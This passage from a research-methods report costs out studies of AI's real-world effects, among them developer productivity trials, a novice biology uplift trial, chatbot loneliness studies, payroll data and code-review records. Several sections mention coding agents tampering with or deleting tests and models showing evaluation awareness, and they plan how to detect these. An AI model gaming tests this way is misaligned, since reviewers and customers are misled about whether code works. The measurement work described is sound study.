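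The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and used AI tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to most developers or to later AI systems.

### Why people count for more than tasks

METR calculated its interval as if the 246 tasks were independent. That is reasonable for a claim about these 16 developers, but AI may help some people more than others, and the institute would want to know about developers outside its trial. As with scenarios, new people are worth more than further tasks from the same people. The standard error of the average effect is roughly

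√[τ²/J + 4σ²/(J × k)]

where J is the number of developers and k the number of tasks each one completes, half of them with AI. τ measures how much the true effect varies between developers, and σ² is the variance of log task time once the forecasts are taken into account. Extra tasks shrink only the second term. METR's interval implies a σ² of about 0.38. The table assumes that τ is 0.2, which means that effects typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, and that each task takes two hours at $150 an hour.

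| Developers | Tasks each | Pay for tasks | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | $72,000 | 18 |
| 16 | 75 | $360,000 | 12 |
| 60 | 20 | $360,000 | 9 |
| 240 | 5 | $360,000 | 7 |

With 16 developers, the margin never falls below about 10 points, however many tasks they do. Recruiting 240 developers gives the best precision, but five hours of calls and preparation for each would add $180,000, compared with $45,000 for 60. Under the same assumption, the interval for METR's first trial would range from 1% less time to 43% more, so it is less certain that AI slowed down developers of this kind in general.

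Drop-out also reduces precision. If a fifth of the participants leave, the institute has to recruit 75 to finish with 60. But if people leave because of the group they are in, replacing them doesn't help, since those who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable. In METR's first trial, developers failed to finish seven tasks they had to do without AI and six they could do with it. Drop-out therefore probably didn't distort that result much, but METR's second trial had a much bigger problem.

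### When developers won't work without AI

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. If tasks again took about two hours, 800 of them would have cost $80,000 in pay, little more than the 246 tasks in the first trial cost.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the study.

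More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR thinks the lower pay made the problem worse, but attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI.

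Suppose AI saves 30% of the time on four tasks in ten and 5% on the rest, for an average saving of 15%. If developers keep half of the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, it measures a saving of about 11%. If they keep all of them out, it measures 5%. A larger trial with the same tasks missing would have a narrower confidence interval but the same bias.

Task time had also become hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Others chose different kinds of tasks when using AI, or produced code of a different quality.

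METR believes the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% over the whole dataset, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. TFD arrived at 20% by assuming that half the data was missing and that AI helped most in the missing half. That number mostly reflects the assumptions, which TFD chose to favour a large effect and doesn't present as a best guess.

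METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as now unreliable. METR has suggested six other approaches:

| Approach | What it avoids | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | Some refusals and withheld tasks | Costs more per hour and misses slow effects |
| Project records and transcripts of agents at work | Asking anyone to give up AI | No random assignment |
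| Questionnaires and studies of how people spend their time | Refusals to work without AI | Developers misjudged AI's effect in the first trial |
| Fixed tasks for everyone | Withheld tasks | Less like developers' own work |
| Automated tests of agents | Recruiting people | Don't measure how much time people save |
| Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI | Choosing tasks by condition | More refusals and lower precision |

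The last option, in which each developer works either only with AI or only without it, would be expensive because it needs many more developers. When each developer works both ways, differences in speed between developers mostly cancel out, and this design loses that advantage. Suppose developers' average times, relative to their own forecasts, differ by about 30%. With 60 developers doing 20 tasks each, the margin of error would then be about 18 points instead of 9. Getting back to 9 would take more than four times as many developers.

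### A laboratory trial with nine successes

A trial can also fail to give a clear answer even if most participants stay to the end. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that people could misuse. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks used low-risk materials to imitate steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

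The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, which would have meant about 45 successes instead of nine. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 27% and 12%. As with rare behaviours in agents, precision depended on the number of cases, here successes, and 22,000 hours in the laboratory produced few.

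METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant and $211,000 per success. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without models, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At the same average cost per participant, a trial of 500 people would cost $6.2 million, but it should cost less because METR says most of the costs are fixed. A larger pilot could have revealed the low success rate before Hong and colleagues committed most of the money.

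The other results are more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Similar numbers dropped out of the two groups, 13 and 12, but the people who remained might not have been comparable. The result for all participants is safer to rely on because it compares the original random groups and counts people who left as failures.

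Recording partial progress is a cheaper way to learn more from each participant. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In this exploratory analysis, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But people who reach a later step may still not finish the task, and a policymaker worried about misuse cares most about whether they finish.

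Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That holds for very large effects, but the interval still includes a more than doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 17%.

Computer-based tests are easier to run than laboratory experiments but may produce different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave beginners up to 13 hours for the longest problems and found that access to models helped them substantially. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis.

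The models were out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial started in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got GPT-5 in the trial's seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The results can't show what beginners could do with that model, and the researchers warn against using them to estimate the worst that the newest systems could do.

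The trial still cost no more than some benchmarks, so field studies are not always the more expensive option. According to METR, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. But developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model for little extra money, whereas repeating the trial requires new beginners, because the original participants have already learned to grow cells. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true if participants can choose freely among the models, but estimating one model's effect separately requires another group of people.

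Even an imprecise result can influence decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results. But the forecasters also saw one another's forecasts, which may also have brought their predictions closer together.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

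Trials can take much less of each person's time when people take part from home. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The conversations averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours per person over the whole trial, compared with up to 156 hours in the laboratory trial. If each participant received $100 (an assumed figure), total pay would be about $98,000. The companion paper from OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports the trial alongside an automated analysis of more than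 3 million ChatGPT conversations.

The 981 participants sent and received more than 300,000 messages, but loneliness is measured per person. Collecting twice as many messages from the same people would improve the description of their conversations but would do little to narrow the estimate of how lonely they became.

A questionnaire at the start helps far more. People who were lonelier at the beginning also tended to be lonelier at the end, with a slope of 0.88. If the correlation was about as high, adjusting for the first score removes 77% of the variance in the final one, which improves precision roughly as much as having four times as many participants.

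For the same amount of daily use, people who talked to the chatbot in either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. These advantages faded with heavier use. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with others and depended on it more.

The results about heavy use are correlations, because participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. People assigned a voice chatbot used it for longer, so their group partly determined their use. Comparing voice and text users with equal use therefore undoes some of the random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

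Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks once they allowed for usage, but they can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell in the control group as well, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. Without that group, the whole decline among chatbot users would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. The study analysed only people who completed all seven days, so it could have missed anyone who left because the chatbot made them feel worse.

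### The institute's trial

The institute plans to recruit 60 developers for 40 hours each at $150 an hour, which costs $360,000. It sets aside another $200,000 for staff and follow-up. That sum is an assumption, but it could break down like this:

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question, design and pilot | 300 staff hours × $100 | $30,000 |
| Recruitment | 190 applicants × 1 hour × $100 | $19,000 |
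| Participants' pay | 60 developers × 40 hours × $150 | $360,000 |
| Supervision | 60 developers × 8 hours × $100 | $48,000 |
| Follow-up of defects | 1,050 tasks × 0.5 hours × $100 | $52,500 |
| Analysis | 500 staff hours × $100 | $50,000 |
| Total | | $559,500 |

The total is about 56% of the institute's budget. The number of applicants is based on an estimate that about one in three takes part, as in METR's first trial. If calls and preparation take five of each developer's 40 hours, the remaining 35 hours each are enough for about 1,050 two-hour tasks across all developers, half with an agent and half without.

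Suppose 10% of tasks done without an agent lead to a defect. If the tasks are independent, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 16% with the agent. It could easily miss a rise to 12%, which might still matter to customers.

The trial would also reveal little about test tampering. If the agent tampers in 1% of tasks, the trial would contain about five cases, far too few to show whether tampering causes defects. The institute would learn whether developers produce more defects overall when they use agents, but would have to investigate the cause separately. Because each developer works both with and without the agent, the trial also can't show what happens when a whole firm relaxes its code reviews.

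More money would solve some of these problems. Paying developers $50 an hour would save $240,000, but METR's experience suggests that some of those who use AI most would then decline to take part. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many developers, and their pay alone would come to $1.44 million. More money can also speed up a study, but only to a point. Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory sessions for all 153 participants in the same eight weeks. A larger staff might have published sooner, but each participant would still have had to attend the sessions.

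A larger budget can't restore the pool of developers who have never worked with agents. Higher pay may persuade developers to work without agents for 20 hours, but Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that they have become slower at doing so. The trial would then compare working with an agent to temporarily giving one up, rather than to never having had one.

The institute also can't use more money to lengthen the follow-up period. If design and recruitment take four months, the tasks two and the analysis two, four months of its year are left for defects to appear. A defect that customers notice after nine months won't be in the results. A firm's older records might cover a longer period, but its developers weren't randomly assigned to use agents.

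The institute should therefore test the design before paying for all of it. Paying a first group of ten developers would cost $60,000. The institute could ask every applicant who declines why, and ask those who join to list all their upcoming tasks, including any they want to leave out. If many refuse to work without an agent or hold back the tasks where it helps most, the institute can still spend the other $300,000 on a different kind of study.

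## Following deployed systems through usage, payroll and survey data

Other studies use records that already exist, such as firms' code histories, payroll companies' records of who works where, and AI developers' logs of what people ask their models. Researchers with access to these records don't have to recruit participants or persuade anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. Paying all of them the trial's rate of $150 an hour would have cost about $19 million for a single 160-hour month, but their employer was already paying them.

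In observational work, most of the money goes on the fixed cost F, which covers negotiating access, protecting privacy, and linking records from different systems. After that, adding another month of data or another million users costs very little. But extra records often don't make the answer more certain, because certainty depends on having data from before people adopted AI and from a comparable group that didn't adopt it.

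### Reading conversations without people

Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical details or trade secrets, so a developer can't simply hand them to researchers. Anthropic's solution is a system introduced in *Clio* (2024), which uses models to summarise millions of conversations without staff having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it protects privacy:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
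2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each cluster.
3. It discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

These steps reduce the risk but may not remove it. *CLIOPATRA* is a study of how to extract private information from the summaries, and an institute should pay someone to attempt this before it publishes such summaries.

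The computing is cheap. If a conversation averages 3,000 tokens and the model costs $1 per million tokens, reading a million conversations costs $3,000. The minimum cluster size is a bigger problem for studying rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, it takes about five million conversations to fill a cluster of 50, even if the system puts every case in the same cluster.

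Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, which matches queries to Claude with the tasks that make up each occupation. It separates automation, where Claude does the task for the user, from augmentation, where Claude helps the user do it. The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer app, while later releases also covered companies that build Claude into their own software. A change between releases may therefore reflect the wider coverage rather than a change in how people use Claude.

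Usage logs show what people do with a model but not what happens to them afterwards. The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional well-being, for example, needed a trial as well as its analysis of conversations. A coding agent's log can show that the agent deleted a test, but it can't show whether a reviewer noticed or whether a customer later ran into a defect the test would have caught.

### The 19% gap in payroll records

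Payroll records, by contrast, show who has a job but not who uses AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) inferred likely use from people's occupations, which they sorted into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Their data came from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026.

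They then looked at workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three it rose by about 10%. Relative to the less exposed jobs, employment in the exposed ones was therefore

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

of what it would have been if it had kept pace, a gap of 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so this isn't evidence of mass job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and didn't lay more of them off.

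The study also shows that this kind of work is cheap to extend. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% with data up to July 2025, and adding eleven months of payroll records raised it to 19%. Researchers running a trial would have had to pay participants for those extra months.

Even with data on millions of workers, the estimate is not very precise, because it compares occupations. In a regression on 608 occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 25 points. Adding more workers in the same occupations would probably narrow that interval very little.

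Older records were more useful. For firms with data since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It returned to near its original level by late 2022, then fell by about another 17 points. If their data had started in January 2021, they would have seen only a long decline, without knowing that the first part reversed a pandemic boom.

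The choice of comparison also matters. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point decline shrank to 9 points. They can't say which figure is better, because education could be a separate cause or part of the way AI affects jobs. The ADP sample also isn't typical of the country. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by 2 points in a national household survey, where the interval included zero.

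The most direct evidence that AI is a cause comes from combining payroll records with the Economic Index. Across occupations, each additional standard deviation of automation went with about 10 points less employment growth for the youngest workers, while augmentation showed no such link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

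### Was it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that much of the decline in junior hiring comes from remote work, which makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. In separate models, a difference of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

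Other evidence is consistent with this. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earn less than others, but finds no consistent negative effect in jobs exposed to AI.

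Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation in the payroll data. When they controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the decline shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The two teams used different data sources, and one defined "junior" by age while the other used role and work history. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

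A larger dataset wouldn't settle it, because the same occupations tend to be exposed to both. The two measures have a correlation of 0.77. If two explanations have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of about

1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.77²) ≈ 2.5

To make up for this, researchers would need about two and a half times as many occupations, and the economy doesn't have them. Records of which firms use AI would help more, although firms that adopt it probably differ from the rest in other ways.

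### When the survey question changes

The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use every two weeks, and received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). With that many responses, an adoption rate of 18% has a sampling error of only about half a percentage point either way.

Changing the survey question moved the reported adoption rate much further. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. EIG, an American research group, gives the rate as 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to rise by nearly three-quarters in two months.

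Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 doesn't make them comparable with the new ones, because the jump differed between industries. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. His figures imply that manufacturing went from about 4.7% to 12.2%, but the national multiplier would have given 8.2%. For professional services, it would have given 39% instead of 33%. Whenever the institute changes a question in its own questionnaires, it can avoid this problem by giving half the firms the old wording and half the new wording for one round.

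The new series can still show recent changes. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of firms from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37% of firms with 250 or more employees.

Surveys also disagree because they count different things. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% of firms with a household survey in which 41% of workers used generative AI at work. In a third survey, of business executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. He thinks most of the difference comes from whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or workers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment and got only 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 points between the Census and executive surveys, and the questions and the people answering them probably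 explain more of the rest than Allen suggests.

These figures don't measure whether AI improved or harmed a firm's work. A firm that used AI once in two weeks counts the same as one whose agents write nearly all its code.

### More code, but few more releases

Studies of software can measure output directly, but their findings depend on which output they count. Developers save changes in small bundles called commits and group these into pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to the project. Developers later package the project as a release that people can install.

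Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers by combining public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with Microsoft's internal usage records. They compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to be using AI in the later year may have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete and two generations of coding agents.

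| Outcome | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A researcher would report a rise of 180% by counting commits but only 30% by counting releases. In four app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

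Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simple model where code (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight,

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This calculation assumes equal weights and simplifies a model with several stages, but it shows why the number of commits is a bad guide to what reaches customers.

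He et al. observed the same bottleneck inside a company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number each reviewer handled also doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

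How much of the increase came from AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, with coworkers whose use didn't change as the comparison group. Their estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on how they separated it from the company-wide trend. Only 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never adopted AI, and more pull requests from the same company wouldn't increase that number.

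The company's records contain some good news about quality, because reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't become a larger share of pull requests. But the number of reverts per developer still rose. At the usage levels of April 2026, it was about 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests per developer had risen to 1.8 times. Customers may well care more about the total number of reverts than about their share of pull requests.

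He et al. didn't have data from the company's issue tracker, where staff and customers report faults. Fixes grew faster than new features, but without the tracker the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones caused by AI. Reverts and follow-up fixes also miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, so the researchers conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

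### Who can get the records

| Who holds the data | What it shows | What it usually lacks | How an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Conversations and agents' actions | What happened afterwards | Published summaries or an agreement |
| Employer | Code, reviews, faults and use of AI tools | Comparable records from other firms | Agreement |
| Payroll company | Jobs, hiring and base pay | Whether each worker uses AI | Agreement |
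| Statistical office | Firms' answers to surveys | Details of how firms use AI | Published tables |
| Public code site | Commits, pull requests and releases | Private code and most customer complaints | Anyone can collect it |

Public code is the easiest data to get. Coding agents often leave explicit traces in it, such as a co-author credit on a commit. *Agentic Much?* (2026) used such traces in 129,134 GitHub projects to estimate that between 16% and 23% had adopted agents. Where there are no traces, a classifier can look for code that AI probably wrote. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) did this for more than 30 million commits. Both methods will miss some use, and neither covers the private code that most firms sell.

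The institute should plan to negotiate for private records rather than count on a legal right to them. The company in He and colleagues' study agreed to share anonymised records but took no part in the analysis. It remains unnamed, and the researchers can't pass on its data, so other teams can't check the results without their own agreement. AI developers promise access to their models under the European Union's Code of Practice, but the institute would still have to negotiate for records of how customers use them.

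Relying on agreements with firms can also bias the results. A firm with embarrassing defect records has good reason to refuse, so the firms that agree may be better run than average. The institute should get firms to agree in advance that it can publish whatever it finds.

### Tracing defects back to altered tests

To find out whether altered tests lead to defects, the institute needs to link four kinds of record:

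- the code history, including every edit to a test
- the agent's logs, showing which changes it wrote and when each team began using it
- review records, showing whether a person examined the change
- bug reports, outages and customer complaints, with dates, severity and the change that caused each one

Much of this has to exist before the firm adopts the agent. Suppose teams that use it now have 13 defects per release and other teams have 11. If the first group had 12 before adoption and the second had 10, both rose by one, and the agent made no measurable difference:

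(13 − 12) − (11 − 10) = 0

Without the earlier figures, the institute would blame the agent for two extra defects. A year of earlier records would also show seasonal patterns and whether the teams' figures were already diverging. The institute can use these records at once if the firm has kept them, but otherwise collecting a year of records would take the institute's whole twelve months.

The firm also has to keep its definition of a defect the same. If it starts using AI to find bugs when it adopts the agent, reported defects may rise even though the software hasn't got worse. The number of severe faults that customers report is less affected by this. Ideally, the firm would choose at random which teams get the agent first. The remaining teams then form a comparison group at almost no cost, as long as they don't start using the agent early.

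The number of cases could be much larger than in the institute's trial. The company in He and colleagues' study produced about 7,000 pull requests a month, and by the end AI wrote about 90% of them. At that rate, AI would write about 37,800 pull requests in six months. If 1% of those contained tampering, that would be about 378 cases, compared with about five in the trial.

A model judge could screen these changes at an assumed $0.09 each. With the 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate from the earlier example, it would flag about 714 changes for people to read. The other costs below are also assumptions.

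| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating access | 200 hours × $100 | $20,000 |
| Legal and privacy advice | 60 hours × $300 | $18,000 |
| Linking and cleaning records | 400 hours × $100 | $40,000 |
| Model judge | 37,800 changes × $0.09 | $3,400 |
| Reading flagged changes | 714 × 15 minutes × $100 an hour | $17,900 |
| Analysis | 400 hours × $100 | $40,000 |
| Total | | $139,300 |

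Another six months of records would cost only about $21,300. Adding a second firm would cost much more, because the institute would have to negotiate again and learn another set of systems. But if the institute wants to know about firms in general, a second firm would be more useful than extra months from the first, because firms review their code differently.

The 378 cases wouldn't prove that tampering causes defects. An agent is more likely to alter a test when the task is hard, and hard tasks lead to more defects anyway. The institute would need to compare these cases with similarly difficult ones in which the agent left the tests alone.

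The institute can check cheaply whether a firm's records are good enough by asking for 50 old bug reports and seeing how many it can trace to the change that caused them. At two hours per report, this would cost $10,000. If most of the reports can't be traced, the institute should look for another firm before it pays lawyers or builds anything.

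## Which steps can be automated, and what that saves

In the institute's study of one firm's records, the model judge accounts for only $3,400 of the $139,300 total cost, so a cheaper judge would save little. To predict what automation will save, the institute needs to know which steps still require people and how much those steps cost.

### What models already do

In capability and propensity tests, models produce nearly all the observations. According to METR, sampling behaviour with tools such as Petri is the simpler part of measuring propensity. The harder part is dealing with evaluation awareness, and METR isn't sure anyone can build simulations realistic enough to prevent it.

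How much grading models can take over is more contested. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a model judge notes on what a successful result should contain and compared its verdicts with people's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.84 and 0.92. However, every case that people labelled "ambiguous" counted as agreement, so the real figure was probably lower. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with evidence-gathering tools on three benchmarks and found that the tools helped only sometimes. For *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, the researchers concluded that human experts were still the best graders of open-ended answers.

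People also have to check the machine's grades, and they sometimes disagree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used 2,160 recorded agent runs and had two people, colleagues at an AI company, label 120 episodes independently. They had to recalibrate and judge compliance with the rules a second time before they settled their remaining disagreements.

In field studies, models can grade records that people would take too long to read. METR (2026), for example, had a model judge estimate how much time coding agents saved its staff. But the results of such studies can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before.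 Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

| Step | Capability | Propensity | Field impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the question | Human | Human: Bloom's users still have to describe the behaviour | Human |
| Building the setting | Partly automated: models can find faulty tasks, but METR pays people to time them | Partly automated: Gupta and colleagues had models write scenarios, but Kissane and colleagues needed real codebases for realism | Human: Hong and colleagues recruited participants, and He and colleagues needed a firm's agreement |
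| Producing observations | Automated: Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts | Automated: METR calls it the simpler part | Human in trials; automated when firms' systems already keep the records, as in He and colleagues' study |
| Grading | Automated if a program can score the result; still human for open-ended work such as *EuroExec* | Partly automated: *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* found high agreement with people, but unclear cases remain | Partly automated: METR used a judge to estimate time saved |
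| Checking the grades | Human: two people labelled 120 episodes for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* | Human: Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts | Human: METR compared its judge with 34 human estimates |
| Interpreting | Human: METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it treats cheating | Human: Kissane and colleagues couldn't tell whether realism changed behaviour | Human: METR staff disagree about Kwa's analysis |

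### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a share a of a study's cost becomes s times cheaper and the rest stays the same. The remaining cost, as a share of the original, is

remaining cost = (1 − a) + a/s

The table shows what would happen if one part of each study became ten times cheaper (s = 10). The study with 90% of its cost automated would cost 0.10 + 0.09 = 19% of its original price, and the one with 20% automated would cost 0.80 + 0.02 = 82%. Even if the automated part became free, the two studies would still cost 10% and 80% of their original prices. These shares are illustrative, but the institute can calculate its own from its planned budgets.

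| Study | Part that becomes ten times cheaper | Share of cost | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity study ($210,000) | Running and grading rollouts | 29% | 74% |
| Propensity study ($210,000) | Building scenarios | 50% | 55% |
| Developer trial ($559,500) | Analysis | 9% | 92% |
| One firm's records ($139,300) | Linking, cleaning and analysing data | 57% | 48% |

Automating the analysis would barely reduce the cost of the trial, because developers' pay makes up 64% of it. But it could halve the cost of studying a firm's records, so automation can make some field studies much cheaper. That saving assumes that models can reliably link bug reports to code changes. If someone has to check every link, much of the saving disappears.

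The formula also applies to calendar time. The trial's timetable allows four months for defects to appear, and faster analysis can't shorten that period.

### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

Researchers often check an LLM judge against people on a small sample, report high agreement, and then run their statistics on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice, mostly by simulating comparisons between groups that didn't differ. A standard test should report a false difference in about 5% of such comparisons, but a biased judge can make that rate much higher. On rating scales, the problem was worst when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a less accurate judge makes enough random errors to hide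 its bias. For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives in about 37% of comparisons.

People don't have to grade everything to correct this. In double sampling, a cheap measurement covers every item and an expensive one covers a random subset. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, applies the idea to model judges:

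1. The judge grades all N rollouts.
2. People grade n of them, chosen at random, without replacing the judge's grades.
3. The evaluator compares the two sets of grades on those n rollouts to estimate the judge's average error.
4. The evaluator subtracts that error from the judge's average over all N.

Suppose the judge flags 13% of 1,000 rollouts for tampering, and people then check 150 of the 1,000. The judge flagged 21 of those 150 (14%), but people find tampering in 18 (12%). The judge therefore overestimates the rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 13% − 2% = 11%.

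Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction and also calculates confidence intervals. Its improved version, PPI++, gives the judge's grades less weight if they predict human grades poorly. The variance of the estimate is then

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where σ² is the variance of the human grades and ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades of the same rollout. Human checks reduce the first term and machine grades reduce the second. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from checking the share

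n/N = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (c_machine/c_human)]

where n is the number of human checks, N the number of machine-graded rollouts, c_machine the cost of producing and grading one rollout by machine, and c_human the cost of one human check. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a general form of this rule. With ρ = 0.8, $2 per machine-graded rollout and $50 per human check,

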